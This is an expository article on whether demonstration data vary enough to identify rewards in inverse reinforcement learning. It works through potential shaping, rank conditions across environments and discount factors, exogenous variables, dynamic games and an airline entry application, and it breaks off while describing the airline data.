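# Whether real demonstration data vary enough to identify human rewards

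## What behaviour in one environment reveals about a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to infer people's goals from a record of their behaviour. It represents those goals as a reward function, which gives each situation and action a number for how much a person values taking that action in that situation. Engineers use IRL when nobody can write the reward down, as with considerate driving or a robot that clears a table. Economists use a closely related method to infer what workers, shoppers and firms want.

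People's behaviour in one setting is consistent with many different rewards, and those rewards can imply different behaviour if the setting changes. This is a well-known weakness of inferring rewards from behaviour. Theorems show that observing people with the same reward in sufficiently different settings determines that reward up to a single harmless constant. Whether existing data from drivers, people who steer robots by remote control, and people who rate language models' answers vary in this way is an empirical question. Answering it requires knowing exactly what a single setting leaves undetermined about the reward.

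### States, actions and soft-optimal choice

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step a person is in a state s and picks an action a. For a driver, the state is the car's position, its speed and the cars nearby, and the actions are braking, accelerating and changing lanes. A transition law gives the probability of each next state s′, given the current state and action. "Environment" here means only this law, so two drivers on the same road face different environments if one has worse brakes.

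The reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much reward one step later counts relative to reward now. With γ = 0.9, ten units at the next step count as much as nine now. The basic theorems assume this exponential discounting, although people may instead discount hyperbolically, in which case their preferences can reverse as time passes.

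A policy π(a|s) is the probability with which the person takes action a in state s. The value v(s) is the total discounted reward the person can expect from state s onward, and the action value adds up what one action brings now and later:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)],

where E averages over the possible next states.

Getting from a reward to a policy takes a behavioural model, that is, an assumed rule of choice. The simplest rule is that people always take the best action. It leaves the observer with very little, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out: all one learns is that the chosen action was no worse than the others, and a constant reward explains any behaviour whatever, because it makes every action optimal. Much of the theory therefore assumes soft-optimal behaviour, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

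π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ).

The number λ sets how noisy the choices are. When λ is near zero, the person almost always takes the best action, and as λ grows, the choices become close to random. The same formula describes someone who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, which measures how evenly the choices spread over the actions. In that case, v includes the entropy bonus. Noise helps the observer work out how much better one action is than another. If a driver takes the left lane twice as often as the right, the left lane's action value must be higher by λ log 2, or about 0.69λ. If the driver always went left, the observer would learn only that the left lane's value is higher.

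### One policy, many rewards

Taking logarithms of the soft-optimal rule gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s). Putting in the definition of Q and rearranging,

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

An observer with a long enough record can estimate π by counting choices and the transition law by counting what followed them. If γ and λ are also known, the only unknown on the right-hand side is v, which cannot be estimated from the record.

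Cao and colleagues prove that the policy alone does not restrict the value function. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns one number to each state, the formula yields exactly one reward for which that policy is soft-optimal and v is the value function. To prove this, they compare v with the actual value function of the reward built from it. The largest difference between the two is at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive; the smallest is at least γ times itself, so it cannot be negative. The two functions are therefore equal.

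Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n numbers in the reward undetermined, one for each state.

If v is zero everywhere, the reward becomes λ log π(a|s), which contains no information beyond the policy itself. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the trivial estimator. It reproduces the behaviour exactly but generally differs from the true reward, so a perfect fit does not show that the reward is correct. It also assumes that the person ignores future rewards. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly make this assumption.

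Any two rewards that explain the same policy differ by a term of the form Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)], where the potential Φ assigns a number to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced the addition of such terms, called potential shaping, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They proved that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and that any other addition may change the optimal policy without further knowledge of the environment. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give the intuition in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explaining that an increase in reward now is offset by a matching decrease at the next step, so nothing changes in the long run.

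### Two rooms

A person moves between two rooms, A and B. In each room they can "stay" or "switch", and both actions always work. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The observer finds that the person picks each action half the time in both rooms.

Someone indifferent to everything would act this way, so any constant reward, including zero, explains the record. A reward of 1 for staying in A, 10 for leaving A, 0 for staying in B and −9 for leaving B also explains it, because staying and leaving then have equal action values in each state.

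| Room | Action | Constant reward | Its action value | Uneven reward | Its action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 6.24 | 1 | 16.24 |
| A | switch | 0 | 6.24 | 10 | 16.24 |
| B | stay | 0 | 6.24 | 0 | 6.24 |
| B | switch | 0 | 6.24 | −9 | 6.24 |

Under the uneven reward, being in A is worth 16.93 and being in B is worth 6.93. The 6.93 is the entropy bonus of log 2 per step, discounted and summed. In A, staying is worth 1 + 0.9 × 16.93 = 16.24 and leaving is worth 10 + 0.9 × 6.93 = 16.24. In B, staying is worth 0.9 × 6.93 = 6.24 and leaving is worth −9 + 0.9 × 16.93 = 6.24. The two actions tie in each room, so a soft-optimal agent chooses each with probability 1/2.

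The uneven reward is the zero reward after shaping, with a potential of 10 for A and 0 for B. Suppose a person starts in A, and ignore the entropy bonus. Staying in A forever gives a reward of 1 at every step, which adds up to 10 after discounting. Leaving at once for B and staying there gives 10 and then nothing. Leaving and coming straight back gives 10 for leaving and −8.1, after discounting, for returning. The person is then in A again, two steps after the start, and the rewards from there on add 8.1 after discounting. Every route totals 10, so the rewards give no reason to prefer one route to another.

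If the door is jammed, "switch" leaves the person where they are. Both actions then lead to the same next state, so only the immediate reward can separate them. The constant reward still predicts that the person will choose each action half the time. The uneven reward predicts that a person in A will try the door about 8,100 times (e to the power 9) as often as they leave it alone, and that a person in B will leave it alone by the same margin. Watching the person can therefore distinguish the two rewards, which no amount of watching could do while the door worked.

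This assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action attempted. Ng and colleagues' shaping terms also depend on the state actually reached, through its potential. With a reward of that kind, trying the door in A when it is jammed would give a reward of 1, the same as staying. An observer who has only seen the door work can't tell which kind of reward the person has, because the two are equal as long as "switch" always leads to the other room.

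The example has four unknown rewards and two observed probabilities, so two quantities remain free, the potentials of A and B. Raising both by the same amount c adds 0.1c to every reward, which changes no choice in any environment with this discount factor. This freedom is harmless, and no record of choices could remove it. If the data leave only this freedom, they identify the reward up to a constant. The difference between the two potentials is a problem because changing it can change choices in other environments.

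### The same problem in econometrics

Economists met the same difficulty in dynamic discrete choice, a field that grew out of John Rust's work in the 1980s. Its models describe a person who repeatedly picks from a short list of options while looking ahead. Rust's own example was deciding when to replace a bus engine. The person always takes the best option, but each option's value includes a private shock that the economist never sees, so the choices look random. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities are those of the soft-optimal rule. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that with matching scales the two models produce the same behaviour from the same reward, so they cannot be distinguished using records of states and choices.

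Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 how to calculate differences in action values from the logarithms of choice probabilities, as in the lane example above. Magnac and Thesmar then worked out how much such data leave undetermined in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002). Ng and Russell gave the problem its present form in machine learning in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), where they characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

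Economists usually solve this problem by assuming the reward for one action in each state. In the bus-engine case, the modeller takes the cost of replacement as given. By the theorem, one known reward per state is enough to determine the rest. In the two-room example, if we assume that staying has a reward of 0 in both rooms, the coin-flipping record implies that switching also has a reward of 0.

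Kang calls this assumption a normalisation and not a restriction, because it rules out no pattern of behaviour. Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous, because a wrong value for the chosen action still fits the data perfectly but may give wrong predictions elsewhere. Both are right, but the second point matters more to anyone who plans to use the reward in a new environment. If the person in the two rooms really had the uneven reward, the assumption that staying has a reward of 0 would be wrong by only one unit in one room, but the forecast for the jammed door would be even odds when the true odds are 8,100 to 1.

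### More data, and why the reward is worth having

A larger sample of the same kind does not help. Two rewards that differ by shaping produce records with identical distributions, so, as Kang says, no estimator based on those records can distinguish them. A million more coin flips in the two rooms would bring the estimated probability of switching closer to one half, which is the value both rewards predict.

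*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for rewards built from a fixed list of features, the error in imitating a demonstrator and the squared error in the reward both fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But the paper weights the reward error by how sharply the fit to behaviour responds to each change in the reward, so a change that leaves behaviour untouched gets no weight. The result is therefore a good guarantee for imitation but doesn't limit reward errors that come from shaping.

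The policy is enough to copy behaviour in the environment where it was recorded, and imitation learning does this without reference to rewards. It is no longer enough when the environment changes. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules respond to the conditions they face, so a rule estimated under one government policy will change under the next. Someone who knows what people want can work out the new rule.

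Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has seldom changed it much, so there was little history to extrapolate from. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and computed what those preferences implied under others. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. Because the tax had varied so little, forecasts like these depend heavily on the economists' assumptions about the form of preferences.

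The largest published application, according to the same survey, depends less on finding the right reward. Researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. On an unchanged road network, any reward that explained the same choices would have led to the same recommendations, so the improvement is not evidence that the researchers found the right one.

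A change of environment would separate the rival rewards. In the example, a single afternoon with the door jammed would be enough. Researchers disagree about how far real data contain similar changes. On the most hopeful view, data that nobody designed for the purpose can suffice. This view rests on a proof by Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments, or in suitable cases two discount factors, identify the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition, a test on matrices, for checking whether a given pair qualifies. Others hold that such data will usually fall short and that someone must choose the environments, which is the setting Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied in 2016. A third group doubts that full identification is needed, since some predictions are the same under every reward that fits the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation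 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) offers a way to check whether the ambiguity in a data source matters for a given use.

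## The case that varied environments identify the reward

A second environment can separate the two parts of an action's value, its immediate reward and the value of what it makes possible later. If people have the same reward in both environments but the same actions have different consequences, only the future part changes.

On this view, getting such data doesn't require a designed experiment. Rolland and colleagues point out that observing one person would be enough if the environment changes over time, the reward stays fixed and the person adapts. They think this suits economics and finance, where conditions change constantly.

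This position relies on a theorem by Cao and colleagues. A wrong reward that explains records from two environments must differ from the true reward by a shaping term common to both. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if only constant potentials produce such a term. They prove that, for a value-distinguishing pair, either no reward explains both records or the records identify the reward up to a constant. The two environments may differ in their transition laws, in the discount factors of the people in them, or in both.

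Identifying the reward up to a constant is also the right target for anyone who wants to reuse it. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) cite their earlier proof that, for any set of environments containing some transition law and all small changes to it, a recovered reward gives optimal behaviour across the set if and only if it is identified up to a constant.

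### Deriving the rank condition

Cao and colleagues' definition is hard to check directly because it refers to every possible potential. Rolland and colleagues turned it into a test on a single matrix.

Write n for the number of states, |S|, and k for the number of actions. For each action a, let T¹_a be the n-by-n table of transition probabilities in the first environment, with a row for the present state and a column for the next. Let v¹ be the list of the first person's values, one per state, and let I be the identity matrix. The formula for the reward from the previous section then reads, for each action,

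r_a = λ log π¹_a + (I − γ₁T¹_a) v¹,

where r_a and π¹_a list the reward and the probability of action a in every state. The second person has the same reward, so

r_a = λ log π²_a + (I − γ₂T²_a) v².

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and collecting the unknowns on the left gives

(I − γ₁T¹_a) v¹ − (I − γ₂T²_a) v² = λ log π²_a − λ log π¹_a.

The reward no longer appears in the equation. We can obtain every term on the right-hand side from the two records, and the only unknowns are the 2n values in v¹ and v².

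One action supplies only n equations, which is too few. But the same values appear in the equations for every action, so the observer can stack all k sets into one system of kn equations. The system's matrix has 2n columns and one row block, [I − γ₁T¹_a, −(I − γ₂T²_a)], for each action a.

The rank of this matrix is the number of independent equations in it, and it can never reach 2n. Add c/(1 − γ₁) to every entry of v¹ and c/(1 − γ₂) to every entry of v². Because the probabilities in each row of a transition table sum to one, the first term on the left rises by c and so does the second, and the difference is unchanged. This is the harmless freedom to add c to every reward. The records therefore identify the reward up to a constant exactly when nothing else is free:

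rank = 2|S| − 1.

If the rank is lower, some other change to the values also satisfies every equation, and Rolland and colleagues show that any such change alters the reward by more than a constant. The condition is therefore both necessary and sufficient, and they prove that it is equivalent to Cao and colleagues' definition. With n environments, the required rank is n|S| − 1.

### The two rooms with an unreliable door

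In the two-room example, a person who chose "stay" and "switch" equally often could have had a constant reward or a very uneven one. Suppose the observer also has a record from a second environment, in which each action has the opposite effect with probability 0.2. "Stay" now keeps the person in the same room with probability 0.8, and "switch" moves them with probability 0.8. The discount factor is 0.9 in both environments. The matrix has four rows and four columns:

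| Action and room | v¹(A) | v¹(B) | v²(A) | v²(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay in A | 0.1 | 0 | −0.28 | 0.18 |
| stay in B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.18 | −0.28 |
| switch in A | 1 | −0.9 | −0.82 | 0.72 |
| switch in B | −0.9 | 1 | 0.72 | −0.82 |

The entry −0.28, for example, is −(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), and the 0.18 next to it is 0.9 × 0.2.

To find the rank, ask which values make all four rows come to zero. Let D¹ be the gap v¹(A) − v¹(B), and let D² be the same gap in the second environment. Subtracting each B row from the matching A row leaves

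0.1 D¹ − 0.46 D² = 0 (stay),
1.9 D¹ − 1.54 D² = 0 (switch).

The first equation gives D¹ = 4.6 D². Substituting this into the second gives 7.2 D² = 0, so both gaps are zero and the values are constant in each environment. The first row of the table then forces the two constants to be equal. Only one degree of freedom remains, so the rank is 4 − 1 = 3, which is 2|S| − 1. If the second environment had been a copy of the first, the rank would have been 2.

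The unreliable door distinguishes the two rewards because they now lead to different behaviour. Someone with the constant reward still chooses at random. In A, someone with the uneven reward gets 9 more for switching than for staying. With the reliable door, switching also lowers the value of the future by 9, which cancels the gain. With the unreliable door, switching only lowers the chance of being in A at the next step from 0.8 to 0.2, which lowers the value of the future by 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4. The net gain is 3.6, so this person switches about 37 times (e to the power 3.6) for each time they stay. In B, they prefer staying by the same margin.

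If an observer saw random choices in the first environment and those 37-to-1 odds in the second, the right-hand sides of the two equations above would be −3.6 and 3.6 instead of zeros. The solution is then D¹ = D² = 10. Substituting that gap into the reward formula recovers the uneven reward, up to a constant.

The four equations determine only three quantities, which leaves one equation as a check. The log-odds of switching in A plus the log-odds of switching in B must be the same in both environments, because the future parts cancel in the sum. If someone chose at random with the reliable door but switched two times out of three in both rooms with the unreliable one, no single reward could explain both records. Cao and colleagues' theorem includes this case, in which no reward exists. More actions give more checks. With 18 states and 5 actions, there are 90 equations. When the rank condition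 holds, 35 of them determine the values, and the other 55 can reveal a false assumption.

### When only patience differs

Two people may face the same transition law and differ only in how heavily they discount the future. A potential that causes trouble must then satisfy (I − γ₁T_a) v¹ = (I − γ₂T_a) v² for every action, which rearranges to

v¹ − v² = T_a (γ₁v¹ − γ₂v²).

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the right-hand side can't either. In other words, the function γ₁v¹ − γ₂v² must have the same expected value at the next step whatever the person does. If only constant functions have that property, then v¹ and v² are both constant and the records identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues express this as a second rank condition. Take the table for the first action, subtract the table for each other action, stack the differences, and require

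rank = |S| − 1.

The condition does not include the discount factors, so in exact arithmetic any difference in patience is enough, as long as people's actions have sufficiently varied effects. In the two rooms with the reliable door, the difference between "stay" and "switch" has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its rank is 1 and the condition holds. A more impatient person with the uneven reward and a discount factor of 0.5 would switch in A about 55 times for each time they stayed. If the door is jammed in both records, the two actions have identical effects, the rank is 0 and no difference in patience helps.

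Cao and colleagues find an especially favourable case in linear-quadratic problems, a standard model in control engineering. In these problems, the state and action are continuous, the next state depends linearly on both, and the reward is quadratic. Any two different discount rates are then enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

A deadline can also help identify the reward within a single environment. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward stays fixed as a known end approaches, behaviour at different distances from the end can identify the reward up to a constant, provided the person can reach every state and the possible routes are varied enough. In the two rooms, a two-step task is enough if it starts in A and has no reward after the end. The person with the uneven reward chooses at random on the first step. On the last step, their choice can't affect later rewards, so in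 A they almost always choose "switch", as they would with the door jammed. The observer needs many repetitions of the task because each one shows the last step only once.

### Tests with known rewards

Cao and colleagues checked their result on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions, fitting a reward numerically from six different starting points. When they used only the exact policy of someone with a discount factor of 0.95, the fitted rewards reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy of someone with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant from every starting point. The remaining numerical errors were about a tenth the size of the earlier ones.

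Cao and colleagues did not check whether their problem met their own condition. Rolland and colleagues did so for 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35 (2 × 18 − 1) in every one.

The algebra predicts this perfect score. The rank falls short only if a set of polynomials in the transition probabilities are all zero. If one pair of environments of a given size meets the rank condition, pairs of that size with randomly drawn transition probabilities will practically always meet it too. This is the best general argument for the optimistic position, since it makes failure the special case. But real environments are not drawn at random, and some kinds of structure in them make all the polynomials zero. For example, a driver's actions cannot affect the weather, and an exogenous variable of this kind makes the rank condition fail however many environments the observer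 has.

Rolland and colleagues' second test uses an agent that moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 100 squares. With probability α, it instead steps to a random neighbouring square. The reward is the square's own value minus a penalty that depends on the direction chosen. Two environments with α = 0.4 and α = 0.2 and the same discount factor of 0.9 met the rank condition, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant. Keeping α fixed and varying the discount factor also worked. This is more encouraging than the random problems for anyone hoping to use existing data, because changing one number, such as the chance of a random step, was enough to recover the reward.

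In all these tests the researchers supplied exact policies and transition laws, so the results confirm the algebra but do not show how much data an observer would need. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must also be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies must not cause large errors in the values.

### Fewer unknowns

An observer can also make the reward easier to identify by assuming more about it, commonly that it depends only on the state. In the two rooms, this assumption rules out the uneven reward, which differs between actions, and a single record of random choices then implies a constant reward. The assumption can be tested. With the reliable door, a state-only reward requires the odds of switching in A to equal the odds of staying in B, so a person who switches more often than not in both rooms cannot have a state-only reward. For state-only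 rewards in general, Rolland and colleagues note that the condition for identification from a single environment is the same as their condition for two discount factors.

A milder assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(s,a) = w₁f₁(s,a) + … + w_d f_d(s,a), so the observer only has to find the weights. A wrong reward can then fit the behaviour only if it differs from the true one by a shaping term that is also a weighted sum of the features, and few shaping terms are. Rolland and colleagues add the d weights to the unknowns, along with the equations that link them to the first person's behaviour. The required rank becomes 2|S| + d − 1 if some combination of the features is constant. If no combination is constant, the required rank is 2|S| + d, and the observer recovers the reward exactly, with no free constant.

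Rolland and colleagues use a standard model of investment as their example, in which a firm decides how much to invest given its stock of capital and its current productivity. Capital and productivity each take 20 possible values, so there are 400 states. The two environments differ in how much productivity fluctuates. With an unrestricted reward, the rank is 552, far below the required 799, partly because productivity is exogenous. Rolland and colleagues then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of three quantities: the firm's sales, its capital after depreciation and its investment. The rank becomes 803 (2 × 400 + 3), and their method recovers the weights exactly.

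That is a large gain from three features that a firm's accounts would show. But the researchers had built the true reward from the same three features, so their list of features was certain to be right. An economist studying a real firm would have to justify the choice of features, because the weights can be unique and still wrong if an important feature is missing.

Features also help with real data because they let us combine records that have different states and values, as long as the same weights appear in both sets of equations. Rolland and colleagues state their result for people who share the same states and actions, but the algebra doesn't require this.

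Even with features, some environments narrow down the reward more than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small gridworlds with the same two features but different layouts. Unlimited feedback in the first layout leaves a strictly larger set of possible rewards than feedback in the second, because the first layout's routes offer fewer trade-offs between the features. A reward learned in the second layout works in both, but one learned only in the first can fail in the second.

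Newer work no longer requires the observer to know the features in advance. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study people acting in one environment, with rewards that may change at every step before a deadline. This leaves far more undetermined than a fixed reward does. The paper considers two assumptions that could compensate.

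The first is sparsity, meaning that the reward changes rarely. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each stretch for as long as one fixed reward can explain the behaviour before starting a new one. They prove that it finds an explanation with the fewest possible changes in polynomial time.

The second assumption is low rank, meaning that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features, which the observer doesn't know. If the rewards at successive steps form the columns of a matrix, the number of features is the matrix's rank. Minimising rank is intractable in general, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard tractable substitute.

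The low-rank method learned a reward from exact behaviour in an open grid of 25 squares. Predictions from that reward for behaviour in a grid with added walls scored −1.252 on a log-likelihood scale where higher is better. The true reward scored −1.250, and the old policy, reused unchanged, scored −1.285. In a grid with squares that tended to trap the agent, the learned reward scored −1.244, the true reward −1.222 and the old policy −1.302.

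The sparsity method needed a lot of data. In 50-step tasks on a grid of 25 squares, where the reward changed five times, it found all five changes from 8 million recorded runs (400 million decisions). It found an average of 3.5 changes from 1 million runs and 1.1 from 200,000. Both methods select the simplest reward that fits the data, so they find the true reward only if it is simple in the assumed way. They can therefore replace varied data only where there is independent reason to believe the true reward is simple in that way.

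### Five conditions

The derivation shows what a collection of data must provide before the optimistic conclusion applies to it.

1. The people share a reward. The method sets two expressions for the reward equal, and if they describe different rewards the equations may still have a solution. Suppose one person in the two-room example has a constant reward and uses the reliable door. The other, who uses the unreliable door, gets 1 more for switching than for staying in A and 1 less in B. Their records pass the consistency check, and the observer recovers a reward that neither of them has.

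2. They share states and actions, or the features that make up the reward. Otherwise no quantity appears in both sets of equations, and the second record says nothing about the first person's reward.

3. Their environments or discount factors are known and sufficiently different. The transition laws and discount factors are the entries of the matrix, so an observer who has only estimates of them can misjudge the rank, and too little difference leaves the rank short or the answer unstable. Wrong discount factors can also rule out the true reward altogether, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows.

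4. The records give adequate coverage. The equations use the logarithm of each action's probability in each state, so an action that nobody was seen to take, or a state that nobody visited, removes equations while the unknowns remain.

5. The behavioural model is correct. The soft-optimal rule is what turns choice frequencies into differences in action value, so if people choose in some other way, the right-hand side of every equation is wrong. Rolland and colleagues show that other strongly convex penalties can replace entropy in the rule, but they leave open whether any of these describes real people better.

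## The case that found data fall short and environments must be chosen

Sceptics of found data (records that nobody designed for the purpose) have two objections to relying on the rank condition. Real environments often contain things that nobody in them can influence, and a preference about those things never affects a choice. Real environments also tend to be alike, and because the condition is a yes-or-no test, a pair of environments can pass it and still carry almost no information about the reward. The sceptics propose that someone should choose the environments to address both problems.

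### Tastes that no choice reveals

Suppose a driver likes sunshine, and each sunny hour on the road gives them 5 more units of reward than a cloudy one, whatever they do. This bonus raises the value of braking, accelerating and changing lanes equally. The driver can't influence the weather, so the expected bonus from future sunshine is also the same after every action. The driver therefore behaves exactly like one who doesn't care about the weather, and would still do so in a rainier city.

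Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, whose next value depends only on its present value, then observing people in different environments cannot identify the reward up to a constant, no matter how many people are observed. This holds even if the variable evolves differently in each environment and affects everything else in the state.

To see why, take any bonus g(e) that depends only on the weather e. It changes no behaviour if it is a shaping term, which requires a potential Φ with

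Φ(e) − γ E[Φ(e′)] = g(e).

Each kind of weather gives one equation and one unknown, and because γ is below 1, the equations always have a solution. The driver's action doesn't appear in them. In a city with different weather, the potential is different but the bonus is the same, so the second record cannot rule out the bonus either. A variable with m values leaves m − 1 degrees of freedom in the reward, besides the harmless constant.

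In Rolland and colleagues' investment model, the rank of 552 was 247 short of what identification required. The exogenous variable, the firm's productivity, has 20 values, so by this count it accounts for only 19 of the missing 247. The other 228 arise because the firm's capital follows the same law in the two environments, so a potential that depends on capital alone gives the same shaping term in both. More varied environments might remove those 228 degrees of freedom, but the other 19 would remain as long as the firm could not influence its productivity.

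Rolland and colleagues found a similar limit in a grid of 100 squares where wind from one of four directions pushes the agent. Records from up to four environments with different wind patterns narrowed down the reward, but records from more environments did not narrow it further.

Optimists can reply that this ambiguity is harmless for predicting choices. If a bonus changes no choice while the variable is exogenous, an observer can set the bonus to zero and still predict correctly in any environment where the variable stays exogenous. For example, Rolland and colleagues could predict the firm's behaviour in a third environment without having identified the firm's reward.

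The reply fails when the purpose is to judge welfare. Suppose a city plans to reduce traffic jams, which no single driver can affect. Records of people driving in traffic show how they handle a jam but not how much they dislike being in one, so the records can't show how much the plan would benefit them. The harmless constant doesn't affect this judgment because it adds the same amount to a person's welfare with or without the plan, whereas a dislike of jams matters more the more jams there are. To measure that dislike, an observer would need records of choices that control exposure to traffic, such as when to leave home or where to live.

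### Environments that are too alike

The second objection applies even when people can influence everything in the state. None of the papers works through the following case, but the algebra is short. In the two-room example, let the second, unreliable door reverse the person's action with probability p instead of 0.2. The two equations for the value gaps D¹ and D² become

(1 − γ) D¹ − (1 − γ + 2γp) D² = b₁ (stay),
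(1 + γ) D¹ − (1 + γ − 2γp) D² = b₂ (switch),

where b₁ and b₂ come from the observed choice frequencies. The determinant of this pair is 4γp. It is positive whenever p is, so the environments meet the rank condition however rarely the second door fails. But solving for the gaps means dividing by 4γp, so when p is small, small errors in the frequencies become large errors in the reward.

The table shows the effect for γ = 0.9. A person with a constant reward switches half the time in every row. The third column gives the number of choices needed to separate the two rewards by two standard errors.

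| Error probability p | How often the person with the uneven reward switches in A | Choices needed to tell the two rewards apart | Error in D¹ if b₁ is wrong by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.3% | about 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 54.5% | about 500 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 50.4% | about 50,000 | 53 |

The true value of D¹ is 10, so at p = 0.001 the error would be far larger than the value itself. Making the environments ten times more alike requires about a hundred times as much data. The two rewards are no closer to each other in the lower rows, and their predictions for a jammed door differ as much as before.

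This calculation assumes that the observer knows how often each door fails. In practice, the observer has to estimate these rates, and estimation errors can make identical environments look different. If both doors fail 20 per cent of the time but the estimates are 19 and 21 per cent, the estimated matrix has full rank, which is 3, although the true rank is 2.

Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. The true environments meet the rank condition if

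σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂).

Here |A| is the number of actions, ε bounds the error in each estimated transition table, and σ is the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix responds to changes in different directions. The smallest is always zero because of the harmless constant, so σ measures the response to whichever other change in values is hardest to detect.

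With two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the margin requires σ to exceed 1.8ε. At p = 0.2, σ is 0.2, so ε can be as large as 0.11. At p = 0.01, σ is about 0.013, so ε must be below about 0.0075. The observer must then know each transition probability to within about 0.004, which takes roughly 2,800 trials of each action in each room, compared with about 200 at p = 0.2. Rolland and colleagues show that ε shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving σ quadruples the data needed. Environments that miss the margin may still identify the reward, and meeting it does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

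### When other people are part of the environment

Drivers and firms act among others who are also making choices. In the September preprint *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) study how much this adds to the problem of identifying rewards. Their typical case is a firm that decides each quarter whether to serve a market. Its reward depends on the state, its own action and what its rivals do at the same time.

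The firm chooses before it sees its rivals' actions, so its choices reflect an average over what they might do. Suppose a rival enters the market half the time. A firm that earns 10 when it is alone and 0 when the rival enters makes the same choices as one that earns 5 either way. An observer needs data in which the rival enters more or less often to tell the two firms apart. Liu and Lin prove that differences in transition laws cannot replace differences in the rivals' policies.

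They also prove how many different rival policies the observer needs. Let M be the number of states, and let K be the number of features through which the rivals' actions can affect the reward, counting a constant as one of them. The minimum is

(MK − 1)/(M − 1), rounded up.

The proof counts the changes to the reward that could leave the firm's choices unaffected. A change that is the same for all of the firm's own actions has MK free numbers. It affects no choice under a given rival policy if its average over the rivals' actions is the same in every state, which imposes M − 1 equations. With E policies, at least MK − (M − 1)E free numbers remain, but the reward is identified only if the sole remaining change is adding a constant, which is harmless.

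With two states and one rival who is either in or out, the observer needs at least three policies. With five such rivals and at least 32 states, the minimum is 7 if the rivals' effects add up and 33 if every combination of rivals can have its own effect. Whenever every combination can have its own effect, the observer also needs two different transition laws.

Meeting these minimums is easier than it looks, and that is Liu and Lin's main concern. Policies in which the rival enters with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can be enough for full rank, yet they are nearly the same. The paper measures this closeness by η, the largest distance between any rival's policy and a common baseline. It proves that, whenever the data identify the reward up to a constant, the smallest relevant singular value is at most

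κ η^d,

where d is the largest number of rivals whose actions matter jointly. The constant κ does not depend on how many environments the observer has, so further environments within the same narrow range can't get around the limit.

The exponent comes from the assumption that rivals choose independently. Suppose two rivals entering together have an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. If each rival's entry probability changes by a small amount η, the joint part of the average changes by about η². The data needed grow as 1/η^(2d), so policies ten times closer together require 100 times as much data when d is 1 and 10,000 times as much when d is 2. The hundredfold increase follows the same rule as the earlier example of the unreliable door.

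Simulations with known rewards showed the same pattern. In a game with one rival, Liu and Lin's confidence intervals for effects that depended on the rival were twice as wide as those for other effects when η was 0.6, and 25 times as wide when η was 0.05. Ordinary confidence intervals treat the estimated transition laws and rival policies as exact. In a game with two rivals, some nominal 95 per cent intervals of this kind contained the true value only 75 per cent of the time, even with 8,000 markets. Liu and Lin's method allows for errors in the estimated laws and policies, and its intervals contained the true reward in 95 per cent of runs.

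### American Airlines and Southwest

Liu and Lin then turned to real data from US government records of domestic flights from 2016 to 2019. They examined the reward of American Airlines, with Southwest as the rival. The sample covers 2,204 route-quarters across 241 routes between the forty largest cities on which both carriers appear. An airline counts as active on a route in a given quarter if it made at least twelve departures.

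The model's 12 states combine three levels of demand with whether each airline was active in the previous quarter. To get different environments, Liu and Lin split the routes into three distance bands and the years into two periods. This gave six groups, each with its own estimates of Southwest's policy and of how demand changes.

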